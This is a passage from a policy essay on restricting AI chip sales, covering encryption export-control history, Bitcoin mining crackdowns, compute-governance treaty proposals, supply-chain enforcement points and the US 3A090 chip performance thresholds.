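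Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley student, challenged the rules in court. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms dealer's licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is a way for programmers to express ideas and that the government can't make people ask permission before they speak. A district judge agreed in 1996. President Clinton then moved most encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses, but the judge found that the new rules had the same flaw.

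The Ninth Circuit upheld Bernstein's victory by two votes to one in May 1999, then withdrew its opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules so that companies could export most consumer encryption after a single review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. *Bernstein v. United States* therefore left no binding appeals ruling, although people often cite it as the case that established code as speech. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the Constitution protects source code as speech, but it didn't decide whether the export rules were lawful.

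The government gave way partly because of the courts and partly because foreign programmers could write encryption too. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, and American companies complained that the rules handed the market to foreign competitors. The government also tried to control encryption through hardware. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip for telephones, which offered strong encryption but let officials hold a spare key to every chip. Few people bought it, since software on an ordinary computer could provide strong encryption without the spare key.

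But the controls did affect ordinary users for most of a decade. Millions of people outside the United States used weak encryption because it came with their browser, and only the more determined looked for stronger encryption. The effects lasted well beyond 2000. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-strength keys.

Judging by the encryption rules, restricting code can slow its spread through popular products but can't keep it from people who really want it. The rules are much weaker evidence about chips, because Bernstein's complaint was that he couldn't publish his ideas, and a company shipping GPUs would struggle to make the same argument. Encryption also ran well on any computer people already owned, so the government had no special machine to restrict.

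### Where AI differs from Bitcoin

Bitcoin and AI both use specialized machines, but Bitcoin can work with almost any number of them. If nine-tenths of the miners left permanently, the rest would process the same payments at the same pace once the network had adjusted its mining difficulty, though it would be cheaper for an attacker to overpower the network. Mining in Iran fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes damaged the country's energy infrastructure in February 2026, and bitcoin payments continued as usual. AI has no such adjustment, so a company that loses nine-tenths of its chips can answer only about a tenth as many questions, and its next big training run takes ten times as long or has to be much smaller.

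Mining is also far easier to split across locations than training a large AI model. Each guess is independent of the others, so a mining machine needs only a short description of the block and a slow internet connection. Ten thousand machines at separate sites do as much work as they would in one building. The chips that train a large model can't yet be spread out like this because they have to exchange results constantly.

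Size also matters more in AI than in cryptocurrency mining. A miner with 1% of the world's hashrate earns about 1% of the rewards, and one with a thousandth of that can join a pool and receive a proportionate share. Large miners get better prices for electricity and machines but otherwise have little advantage. In AI, a bigger training run can produce a model with abilities that smaller models lack, and a thousand small models don't add up to one large one. A miner who splits a mine into small hidden sites loses some efficiency, but a developer who does the same with an AI cluster might be unable to build the model it wanted.

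Sastry and colleagues argue that large AI clusters are detectable partly because they draw so much power, but China's miners are a difficult case for that argument. If a machine uses about 20 joules for every trillion guesses, a reasonable figure for recent models, China's 115 EH/s takes about 2.3 gigawatts, enough to run roughly 1.8 million H100s in their servers, not counting cooling. China's government has unusually strong control over its territory and power grid, yet it has failed to eliminate an illegal industry of that size in five years.

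Mining has continued in China partly because of a lack of will to stop it. The South China Morning Post describes miners taking advantage of cheap electricity and a data-centre boom in energy-rich provinces, where a local official may see little reason to turn away a paying customer. Miners are also hard to find, because they use off-grid electricity and small sites scattered over a wide area, according to the Cambridge centre. If an inspector is on the way, they can shut down and lose only the income from those hours. Frances (2026), in *Bitcoin News Today*, reports that AI customers expect a service that is nearly always available, and estimates that AI infrastructure costs $8–15 million per megawatt, against $0.7–1 million for mining. A raid on an AI site would therefore cost its owner much more. China's experience suggests that inspectors can use electricity consumption to find a huge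 data centre, but not reliably to find a thousand small ones.

Cryptocurrency miners could also move elsewhere, because a bitcoin is worth the same whether someone mines it in Sichuan or Texas, and places with cheap electricity wanted the business. By the end of 2021, the US state of Georgia had 30.76% of American mining, and the Cambridge centre suggests that favourable state laws helped attract miners. Kazakhstan also welcomed miners until power cuts led it to raise their taxes and pursue unregistered mines. It has since dropped out of the top ten mining countries. Even a government that bans mining may want the income. Venezuela reaffirmed its total ban in May 2026, yet its hashrate rose by about 20% that quarter, and Philpot quotes an industry expert who says the state does most of the mining.

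AI developers would have similar reasons to leave a country that banned their chips, and other countries would be at least as eager to host them. The miners could take their machines abroad because China banned mining but not the export of mining equipment. A country that only outlawed AI data centres would probably get the same result. If the main chip-producing countries banned sales, however, a developer could still move its existing chips but would have trouble buying more in its new location.

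Profit has moved bitcoin miners more effectively than bans have. *Bitcoin Miners Built an Empire. AI Wants the Power* (In Bitcoin We Trust, 2026) reports that American hashrate fell from about 389 EH/s to 335 EH/s in the year to autumn 2026, as the price of bitcoin dropped and AI companies bid for the same power connections. According to the article, the data can't separate the effect of AI from that of low mining profits, but no government ordered those miners to stop.

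### The mining-machine makers

Bitcoin mining first ran on ordinary computers, then on GPUs. Since about 2013, only chips built solely to compute Bitcoin's hash function have been efficient enough to mine at a profit. Three companies founded in China, Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan, make more than 90% of the mining machines. Most of their advanced chips come from TSMC and Samsung, the two leading chip foundries. Production of mining hardware is therefore about as concentrated as production of AI hardware, and a government that wanted to stop Bitcoin could have tried to stop the machines at the factory.

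No government seems to have seriously tried to ban sales of mining machines. China was best placed to, but in 2021 it concentrated on closing mines and left manufacturers free to export. A Chinese notice from February 2026 comes closest, telling provinces to prevent manufacturers from selling the machines or providing related services inside China, according to the translation in MEXC's *Multiple ministries issued a notice on further preventing and handling risks* (2026). Fakti.bg reports that the notice also bans making the machines, but the translated text mentions only sales and services. Foreign miners can still buy from Chinese companies. Nvidia slowed cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards in 2021, but that was a business decision.

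Bitcoin's survival is therefore weak evidence about a ban on GPU sales. It shows what happens when one country forbids an activity while the equipment is still sold everywhere else. The chip export controls the United States introduced in 2022 are a much closer test, because they target the equipment itself.

Even a worldwide ban on new mining machines might not have stopped Bitcoin. Existing machines would have kept running for years, and mining would have become easier as they wore out. Other cryptocurrencies could have dropped mining, as Ethereum did in September 2022. It switched to a system in which people deposit coins for the right to add blocks. The switch cut Ethereum's electricity use by more than 99%, and it now runs on ordinary computers.

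A ban on sales of new computing hardware would harm AI development more than Bitcoin. Bitcoin processes payments just as well with a fixed or shrinking stock of machines, so the ban would do its users little harm. The leading AI developers rely on having many more chips each year, and if they couldn't buy more, they would lose one of their main ways of making better models.

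## Choosing the aim of a ban and the point where it applies

People who want to ban GPU sales have different aims. Some want to keep AI chips away from a rival country. Others want to limit the world's total compute, stop developers from training more powerful models, or end the production of advanced chips. A rule that suits one of these aims can be nearly useless for another.

### Selling, making, owning and using

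A sales ban applies when a chip changes hands. It suits an industry with few sellers, and officials can check compliance using company accounts and shipping records. It doesn't cover chips that people already own, and it can miss companies that make their own. Google currently gets its finished TPUs from Broadcom, so a sales ban would cover them. But if the law applied only to finished chips, Google could avoid it by hiring TSMC to manufacture its designs instead of buying chips.

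A production ban would close that gap, because factories would have to stop production no matter who the customer is. But it would need the consent of the countries that host the factories, above all Taiwan and South Korea, whereas a government can ban sales by its own companies without asking anyone abroad.

A ban on possession also covers chips that companies bought years ago. Officials have to find the owners, take the chips and probably pay for them. A ban on use lets owners keep their chips but forbids certain activities, such as training runs above a set size. Inspectors then need to know what owners are running on the chips, which is much harder than counting them. China's action against Bitcoin mining was a ban on use, and many miners escaped it by shipping their machines abroad.

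Some campaigners want several of these rules at once. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that combines export controls, production quotas, a registry of chips and their owners, and hardware limits that block very large training runs. They compare their technical, tracking and legal measures to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if you remove one. A worldwide pause probably does need all three, but a government with a narrower aim could manage with less. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that strict control of even one part of the chain can be useful.

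### Which rule suits which aim

A sales ban is well suited to keeping chips from one country, since the chips have to be sold and cross a border to get there. The United States has used export controls against China this way since 2022. Such a ban doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount of compute. TSMC and the memory makers already sell all the AI parts they can produce, so a chip that Nvidia can't sell in one country will usually go to a buyer in another.

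Sometimes a government wants to change where compute is located rather than reduce the world's supply of chips. The US "diffusion rule" of 2025, which the government later repealed, capped chip exports to a middle tier of countries and required big American cloud companies to keep at least half of their compute at home. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that officials wanted to concentrate the training of the largest models in the United States and trusted countries, and to make other countries depend on American AI infrastructure before China could offer an alternative.

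Limiting the world's total compute requires limiting production. At the end of 2025 the world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship more than that in 2026. Governments that spent 2026 negotiating would end the year with more than twice as much compute to deal with.

If all production stopped, total computing power would level off and then fall, because AI chips typically last only a few years. That lifespan comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Governments that wanted to hold computing power steady could set a production quota large enough to replace worn-out chips, an option the draft includes.

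A sales ban is a poor way to stop the training of more powerful models, at least for the first few years, because the leading developers already have the chips. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit. At the same speed per chip, 100,000 H100s would take less than three hours. OpenAI already uses well over a million H100-equivalents, so it could keep training large models for years without buying another chip.

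Stopping those runs requires limiting how chips are used. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into any one neural network and a limit on how fast an AI system may run afterwards. A sales ban would still help by making it harder to build a secret cluster.

A cap on training also has to apply nearly everywhere. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next country might need a couple of years. The cap would also weaken over time, because they cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After two years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that takes nine times as much computation today.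 So they would also ban some research into better algorithms and more efficient chips, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

Governments that wanted to end advanced chip production would have to close factories and stop companies from supplying them with machines. A sales ban would add little beyond covering finished chips in warehouses. The case for acting at the factory is an old one. *Bring “Ban faster SIMD semiconductors” into the Overton window*, a forum post, compares AI chips to enriched uranium. (SIMD chips, which include GPUs, apply one instruction to many numbers at once.) Many people understand the physics of a simple atomic bomb, but producing the material takes a huge industry, so nuclear controls concentrate on the material. The post proposes banning or severely limiting faster chips, which is milder than closing factories. Developers could then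 buy more of the slower ones.

### Four published designs

Four recent proposals turn these choices into rules. All come from people who fear that building superintelligence too soon could lead to human extinction. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at every mental task.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made that argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, they defend making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight H100s without monitoring. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. They don't claim that eight is exactly right. They argue that nobody should try to find out exactly how large a data centre can safely get, because a limit set too low would hamper a few people's projects, while one set too high would kill everyone.

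This is a limit on possession. People could still buy chips up to the limit, and anyone with more would have to accept monitoring. Under *Article VII* of a draft treaty on the same website, an international agency would continuously check how the owners of large clusters use their chips. A limit per person has a gap, since a hundred friends could buy eight chips each and connect them.

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues addresses that gap by applying its limit to clusters of chips instead of owners. Both the draft and the eight-chip limit come from people at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares is president. The rules would apply to any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, if the chips are in the same place, have fast connections or work together on a job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Because the limit also covers memory, 41 linked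 RTX 5090 gaming cards would exceed it.

Each country would have 120 days to register its clusters and bring them into declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners, but smaller groups of chips might have to move. Training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and larger runs would be illegal without a special exemption.

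Buyers in member countries could still buy AI chips, but officials would track the sales. Countries outside the treaty would normally get none, and any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The draft is therefore very strict about training but would leave most of today's chip trade legal.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published its own design in *AI 2040*. In its Plan A scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo wants to replace a race with roughly a decade of slower, more open development, according to a summary of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

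In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, defends its chip rules against critics who see the plan as a surveillance state. Under the rules, chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* adds that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips. They would also trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that both could audit. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely.

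Plan A as published is closer to a licensing system than to a cap on total compute. It controls who has the chips and what they do with them, but according to a critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, it permits up to 100 billion H100-equivalents for ordinary monitored use, about 5,000 times the world's stock at the end of 2025. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would rather cap total compute, restricting the supply heavily while letting research on algorithms continue, and guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years.

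Plan A also leaves unclear how the two governments would settle disputes. The same critic complains that it has detailed rules for watching chips but no procedure for deciding what people may do with them. In one scene, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to ban a new training method. Kokotajlo's group replied that it had debated how much structure to include and that even case-by-case bargaining would be better than the present situation. The plan would also put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where each side could destroy the other's. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman says this could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm.

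David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, proposed in April 2026 that governments get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would compensate the chip companies and buy back chips from anyone who handed them in, perhaps at well above the market price. Governments would also have to check on each other, and might need to watch people who had worked in the industry to make sure they weren't starting again in secret. Krueger had earlier told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that specialised hardware was the main point at which international regulation could work.

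| Design | Chips covered | Who may still buy | Who enforces | Existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip limit | More than about eight H100s per person | Anyone, with monitoring above the limit | An international agency | Owners keep them but accept monitoring above the limit |
| MIRI treaty draft | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Buyers in member countries | The United States and China, through a joint technical body | Owners register them within 120 days and keep them at monitored sites |
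| Plan A | AI chips | Registered customers | American and Chinese inspectors | Governments trace them and move them to audited data centres |
| Krueger's proposal | Advanced AI chips and the factories that make them | Nobody | Governments, under an international agreement | Governments buy them back and get rid of them |

Only Krueger's proposal would ban sales completely, as a side effect of leaving no chips to sell. The other designs let sales continue because existing AI is useful and their proponents believe inspectors can keep track of the hardware.

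If an agreement failed while the data centres were still standing, the race could resume within days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this. They estimate that if governments had dismantled the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They still prefer to keep the chips because they are optimistic about monitoring. Plan A expects its deal to break down eventually, so it would use the chips for safety research while the deal holds.

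Dismantling would make later cheating easier to spot, since any advanced AI chip factory still running would be breaking the rules. But it would also make hidden chips more valuable. A government that secretly kept 100,000 GPUs would have a tiny share of the world's compute under Plan A, but might have most of what was left under Krueger's proposal.

Krueger is also optimistic about the side effects. He argues that consumers would mainly give up AI, because phones and laptops haven't improved much in the past decade. But AI chips have taken up only a small part of the advanced factories' output, and makers of phones and other devices would have to find room for their orders at older plants.

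### From ASML to the computer shop

Governments also have to decide where along the supply chain to apply a ban. They have never tried to stop the whole AI industry at any of these points, so the delays below are rough estimates based on how long each stage of production takes.

| Point | Who would have to obey | Delay before AI developers notice |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, plus makers of older machines | A year or more |
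| Fabrication | TSMC and SMIC, with Samsung and Intel as possible substitutes | Several months |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron and CXMT | A few months |
| Design firms | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and some smaller firms | Days to weeks |
| Data centres | Five companies with 71% of AI compute, and many smaller owners | Hours to months |
| Shops | Thousands of retailers and private sellers | Days, but with little effect on large developers |

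ASML is one company in one country, so a ban would be easiest to police there, but it would also be slowest to take effect. TSMC would keep using the lithography machines it has, so a ban on new ones would limit expansion without reducing current output. Ordering ASML to stop servicing EUV machines would work faster, because they need regular maintenance and spare parts, but it would also disrupt phone chip production. An EUV ban wouldn't stop SMIC from making Huawei's chips, because it already makes them without EUV machines.

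At TSMC, an advanced wafer spends about three months in the plant, and packaging and server assembly take more time. Developers would therefore keep receiving chips for several months after an order to stop. Scher and colleagues believe that only two or three plants can run the family of processes behind most AI chips. They also say that AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. So TSMC could refuse AI orders and keep making phone chips, which would do much less damage than closing the plants.

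Any agreement would have to include Taiwan, which most governments don't recognise as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's existing arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under a deal with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

High-bandwidth memory may be a better place to apply a ban than lithography, though it gets less attention. Its three main makers have effectively sold out, so buyers would have little spare stock. Most of this memory goes into AI chips, so ending its production would do little harm to phones and laptops, and the manufacturers could use some of the freed capacity for ordinary memory. AI chip designers could switch to the kind of memory used in gaming cards, but their chips would then read a model's weights more slowly.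 China's CXMT would be the main holdout.

The United States could do the most by itself if it applied a ban to design firms, because four American companies design most of the AI chips made outside China. These companies know their direct customers and could stop deliveries within days. Chips that had already reached Foxconn or Dell would still get to buyers unless the ban covered server makers too. Foreign firms could try to replace the American designs, but developing a new AI chip usually takes years, and they would need TSMC to make it.

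A government that wants to reduce the compute in use immediately has to act at the data centres. Most of the large ones are in the United States, so here too the country could do a lot alone. A cooperative owner can disconnect its chips in hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors with access could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Scher and colleagues expect that searching for large data centres would take days or weeks, and that moving smaller clusters would take longer.

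Quick measures are mostly easy to reverse. A data centre that is switched off can be running again the next day, so inspectors would have to keep watching it for as long as the ban lasted. A ban on lithography machines would take years to have an effect, but a country trying to escape it would also need years to build a replacement industry. Governments that wanted a ban to be both fast and lasting would need to act on the data centres first and the factories soon afterwards.

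Shops are the worst place to start a ban. Thousands of retailers sell graphics cards, and private owners resell them online. Most shops could stop selling them within days, but companies like OpenAI don't get their chips from shops. A retail ban would mainly affect gamers, video editors and hobbyists who run small models at home. It would matter to the leading developers only if they had lost access to data-centre chips and started building clusters from gaming cards.

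## Defining which chips are covered

A law that banned sales of "GPUs" would cover too much. Almost every phone and laptop has a small GPU that draws the images on its screen. Gamers buy larger ones, film studios render special effects on them, and scientists use them to simulate weather and molecules.

A law that named only GPUs would also cover too little, because many AI chips aren't GPUs. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium send numbers through a grid of arithmetic units, each of which passes its inputs to the next. Cerebras, Tenstorrent and d-Matrix have other designs, and OpenAI has its own chip, Jalapeño, according to *SPMW* (2026), a paper on designing such processors. AI companies would buy these chips instead, and Nvidia would have an incentive to stop calling its products GPUs. American export rules avoid this problem by defining chips by what they can do.

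### The formulas in 3A090

The definition is entry 3A090 on the US list of goods that need an export licence for some destinations. Its wording appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The entry mentions GPUs, TPUs, neural processors and several other types, but whether a chip is covered depends mainly on two numbers. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

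TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Engineers count that as two operations, which is why the formula starts with a 2. TPP is therefore the datasheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the numbers multiplied. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800 either way. If a chip's score differs by bit length, the highest one counts.

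Many datasheets list a speed that is twice the real one for most work, because it assumes that half of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. The rule uses the speed without this doubling.

The second number is performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. It stops a company from avoiding the rule by splitting one big chip into several small ones. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four, each piece would score about 3,960, below the main threshold of 4,800, but its performance density would be unchanged, so the rule would still cover it. Only dies with modern three-dimensional transistors count towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap dies with older, flat transistors.

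| Class | Thresholds |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A third class, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately from a processor. Chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres fall outside the first two classes if their TPP is below 4,800. In November 2026, officials changed which sales need a licence, but they still use 3A090 and TPP to identify the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

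A foundry or packaging company may not know how fast a customer's chip will be, so it must presume that an advanced chip belongs in the top class unless it can show otherwise. Under the 2025 text, one way was to show that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, a number the foundry can estimate from the area of the die. An H100 has 80 billion. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, which allows for some progress. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for some designers.

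### Four chips worked through

The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022, does 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of 608.4 square millimetres, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090*. Multiplying 660.6 by 8 gives a TPP of 5,285, 10% over the main threshold.

Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090D for China. It has 456 tensor cores, the units that multiply tables of numbers, compared with 512 in the original, and runs at the same top clock speed, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Cut-Down GeForce RTX 4090D For China Is Now Official*. If TPP falls in proportion to the number of tensor cores, the 4090D's should be about 4,707, or 2% below the threshold. Its density would still put it in the top class if Nvidia marketed it for data centres, but it avoids this because Nvidia sells it to gamers.

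Nvidia designed the H20, a data-centre chip, for the Chinese market. It does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Glenn K. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists 1,978.9 trillion for the H100. Both chips use the Hopper design, which has a die of 814 square millimetres, according to EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB*.

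| Chip | Speed × bits | TPP | Density | Result under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 × 8 | 5,285 | 8.7 | Covered |
| RTX 4090D | 588.4 × 8 | 4,707 | 7.7 | Exempt as a gaming card |
| H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Below both classes |
| H100 | 1,978.9 × 8 | 15,831 | 19.4 | Covered |

Another 32 points of TPP would have put the H20 in the lower class. It also needed a large die to stay out of that class, because at the same speed any die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have had a density above 3.2. Nvidia therefore used as much silicon as in an H100 to make a chip with 15% of the TPP.

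### Products built to fit the rule

Nvidia has designed chips around the definition since it first appeared. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), the original rule of October 2022 covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. A chip below either limit was not covered, so Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 and sold the slower versions to China as the A800 and H800.

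Officials could have moved the limits or dropped one of them. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), quoted in CNAS's *America's Commercial Sanctions on China Could Get Much Worse*, said a limit on speed alone would be simpler than balancing speed against links. Such a limit could also cover gaming GPUs. In October 2023 the government removed the link test and introduced the simpler classes, as set out in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rules covered the RTX 4090, a gaming GPU.

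Within weeks Nvidia had three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) admitted in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that they had thought the new rule closed every conceivable loophole. By Nvidia's specifications, the L2 has a TPP of 1,544, just under 1,600, and the L20 has a density of 3.14, just under 3.2.

Patel and colleagues also reported an estimate, made before mass production, that the H20 would run language models over 20% faster than the H100. The estimate is plausible because the H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 4 terabytes per second, while Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* lists 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the older chip. Faster memory helps with inference, but TPP doesn't measure memory speed. The H20 is still much worse for training, which needs more arithmetic.

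*Part III* of a series on building enforcement into AI chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that the October 2023 definition succeeded in covering the relevant chips, citing as evidence that buyers then turned from legal workarounds to smuggling. This is too generous, because the H20 was legal and very good at inference. In April 2025 the US government had to tell Nvidia separately that the H20 needed a licence because of its memory and link speeds, though it later relaxed its position.

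### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

The United States had tried to define dangerous computers by speed once before. To stop rivals from using supercomputers to design nuclear weapons or break codes, officials scored each machine in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In the early 1990s, a computer counted as a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS. By 1994 the government had raised the threshold to 1,500.

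Later limits depended on the buyer's country. These were the limits for civilian buyers in the group that included China, Russia and India:

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in just over six years because ordinary machines kept reaching it. In 1999, Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as so fast that the US government classified it as a weapon.

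In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that officials had justified the 1995 increase with a study that offered little evidence for its conclusions about which computers were too common to control. The officials also hadn't worked out what rivals' armed forces could do with the faster machines. In December 2000 the office called the system ineffective. It restricted single machines, but a buyer could link many weaker, unrestricted computers into a cluster faster than the rules allowed. NASA researchers had built a cluster of this kind from 16 ordinary processors in 1994. The office also thought MTOPS was an outdated measure.

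The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the earlier formula with weighted teraflops, a measure agreed on by an international group of exporting countries. The limit started at 0.75 weighted teraflops and had reached 29 by 2018.

Pooling weaker chips is a problem for AI chip rules too, and Ansari notes that export controls alone can't prevent it. But pooling works less well for training large AI models, which requires fast links between chips, than it did for many scientific calculations in the 1990s.

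The 4,800 threshold is becoming outdated, much as the MTOPS limits did. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubles every 1.43 years. Among gaming cards, the RTX 4090 exceeded the threshold by 10% in 2022, and its successor, the RTX 5090, by 40% in 2025. If officials don't change the threshold, it will probably cover mid-priced gaming cards within a few years.

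Officials in the 1990s mostly faced pressure to raise their thresholds, but with AI, improving algorithms also give officials a reason to lower them. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to keep renegotiating the thresholds.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Another approach is to sell chips that can't do the forbidden job. Nvidia tried this in 2021, when Ethereum miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers couldn't find any. The software for its RTX 3060 detected signs of Ethereum's mining calculation and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia said that the software, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another, so that users couldn't remove the limit.

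In March 2021, less than a month after Nvidia's RTX 3060 gaming card went on sale, the company accidentally released a test version of its software without the card's limit on Ethereum mining speed. Nvidia extended the limiter to new versions of its other gaming cards that spring. By August, programmers had found ways to reach about 70% of the limited cards' normal mining speed, and some miners used the idle capacity to mine a second currency. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the cards. Ethereum stopped using miners four months later, and Nvidia dropped the limiter.

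The limiter made the cards less attractive to miners for about a year. It failed because the chip could still do the calculation. Miners owned the cards, so they could keep changing their programs until the detector no longer recognised them.

Nvidia used a sturdier method for the RTX 4090D. The card has limits in its software and firmware, but TechPowerUp reports that Nvidia also enabled fewer of the chip's processing blocks, 57 instead of the RTX 4090's 64. New software can't easily bring back disabled hardware. A government that wanted weaker chips would do better to require that hardware be disabled than to rely on software designed to detect AI work.

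### Separating gaming cards from AI chips

To make a gaming card that is bad at AI, Nvidia would have to weaken the card's AI arithmetic without harming its graphics. Nvidia began adding tensor cores, which speed up AI arithmetic, beside the more general cores in its GPUs in 2017, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. In principle, it could leave tensor cores out of gaming cards.

Nvidia couldn't easily remove only the tensor cores from the RTX 4090, because each block of general cores comes with a fixed number of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaker says Nvidia's RTX 4090D to use hamstrung GPU variant*. The 4090D therefore has 11% fewer of both kinds. It was only 5.5% slower on average across 16 games, in tests reported by 3DTested's *Nvidia's made-for-China RTX 4090D is only 5% slower in gaming performance*.

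In the next generation, Nvidia was better able to reduce AI speed without reducing graphics performance. The RTX 5090D, the version for China, has nearly the same graphics specifications as the RTX 5090 but 29% less AI speed, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*. The advertised speeds are for 4-bit numbers and include the doubling for zeros. Without the doubling, the TPP is 6,704 for the RTX 5090 and 4,750 for the RTX 5090D, which is again just below the threshold.

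Removing AI ability altogether would be much harder. The RTX 4090's general cores alone do 82.6 trillion 32-bit operations per second, according to the specifications in *RTX 4090*, a page from a company that rents out GPUs. That is a TPP of 2,643, so a 4090 without tensor cores would still have a higher TPP than the H20. Removing the tensor cores would also hurt gamers, because many games use them to sharpen images and generate extra frames.

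In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) suggest that a better definition could separate gaming chips from AI chips. They simulated many chip designs that complied with the US rules, and the best one generated answers 27% faster than their baseline, a restricted chip. TPP was therefore a poor guide to how well a chip would run AI. Adding limits on features of a chip's design let them predict its performance up to 42.4 times more precisely. They argue that such limits could steer companies towards gaming chips that are inherently weak at AI, and that the rules would no longer depend on how a company markets a chip.

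Others would exempt gaming cards. Aarne and Petrie doubt that enough of them exist for anyone to stockpile a serious AI cluster's worth, and think inspectors and intelligence agencies would notice a large company or state that tried. Supporters of the Chip Security Act, an American bill on tracking AI chips, also stress that it targets data-centre GPUs and not gaming cards, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

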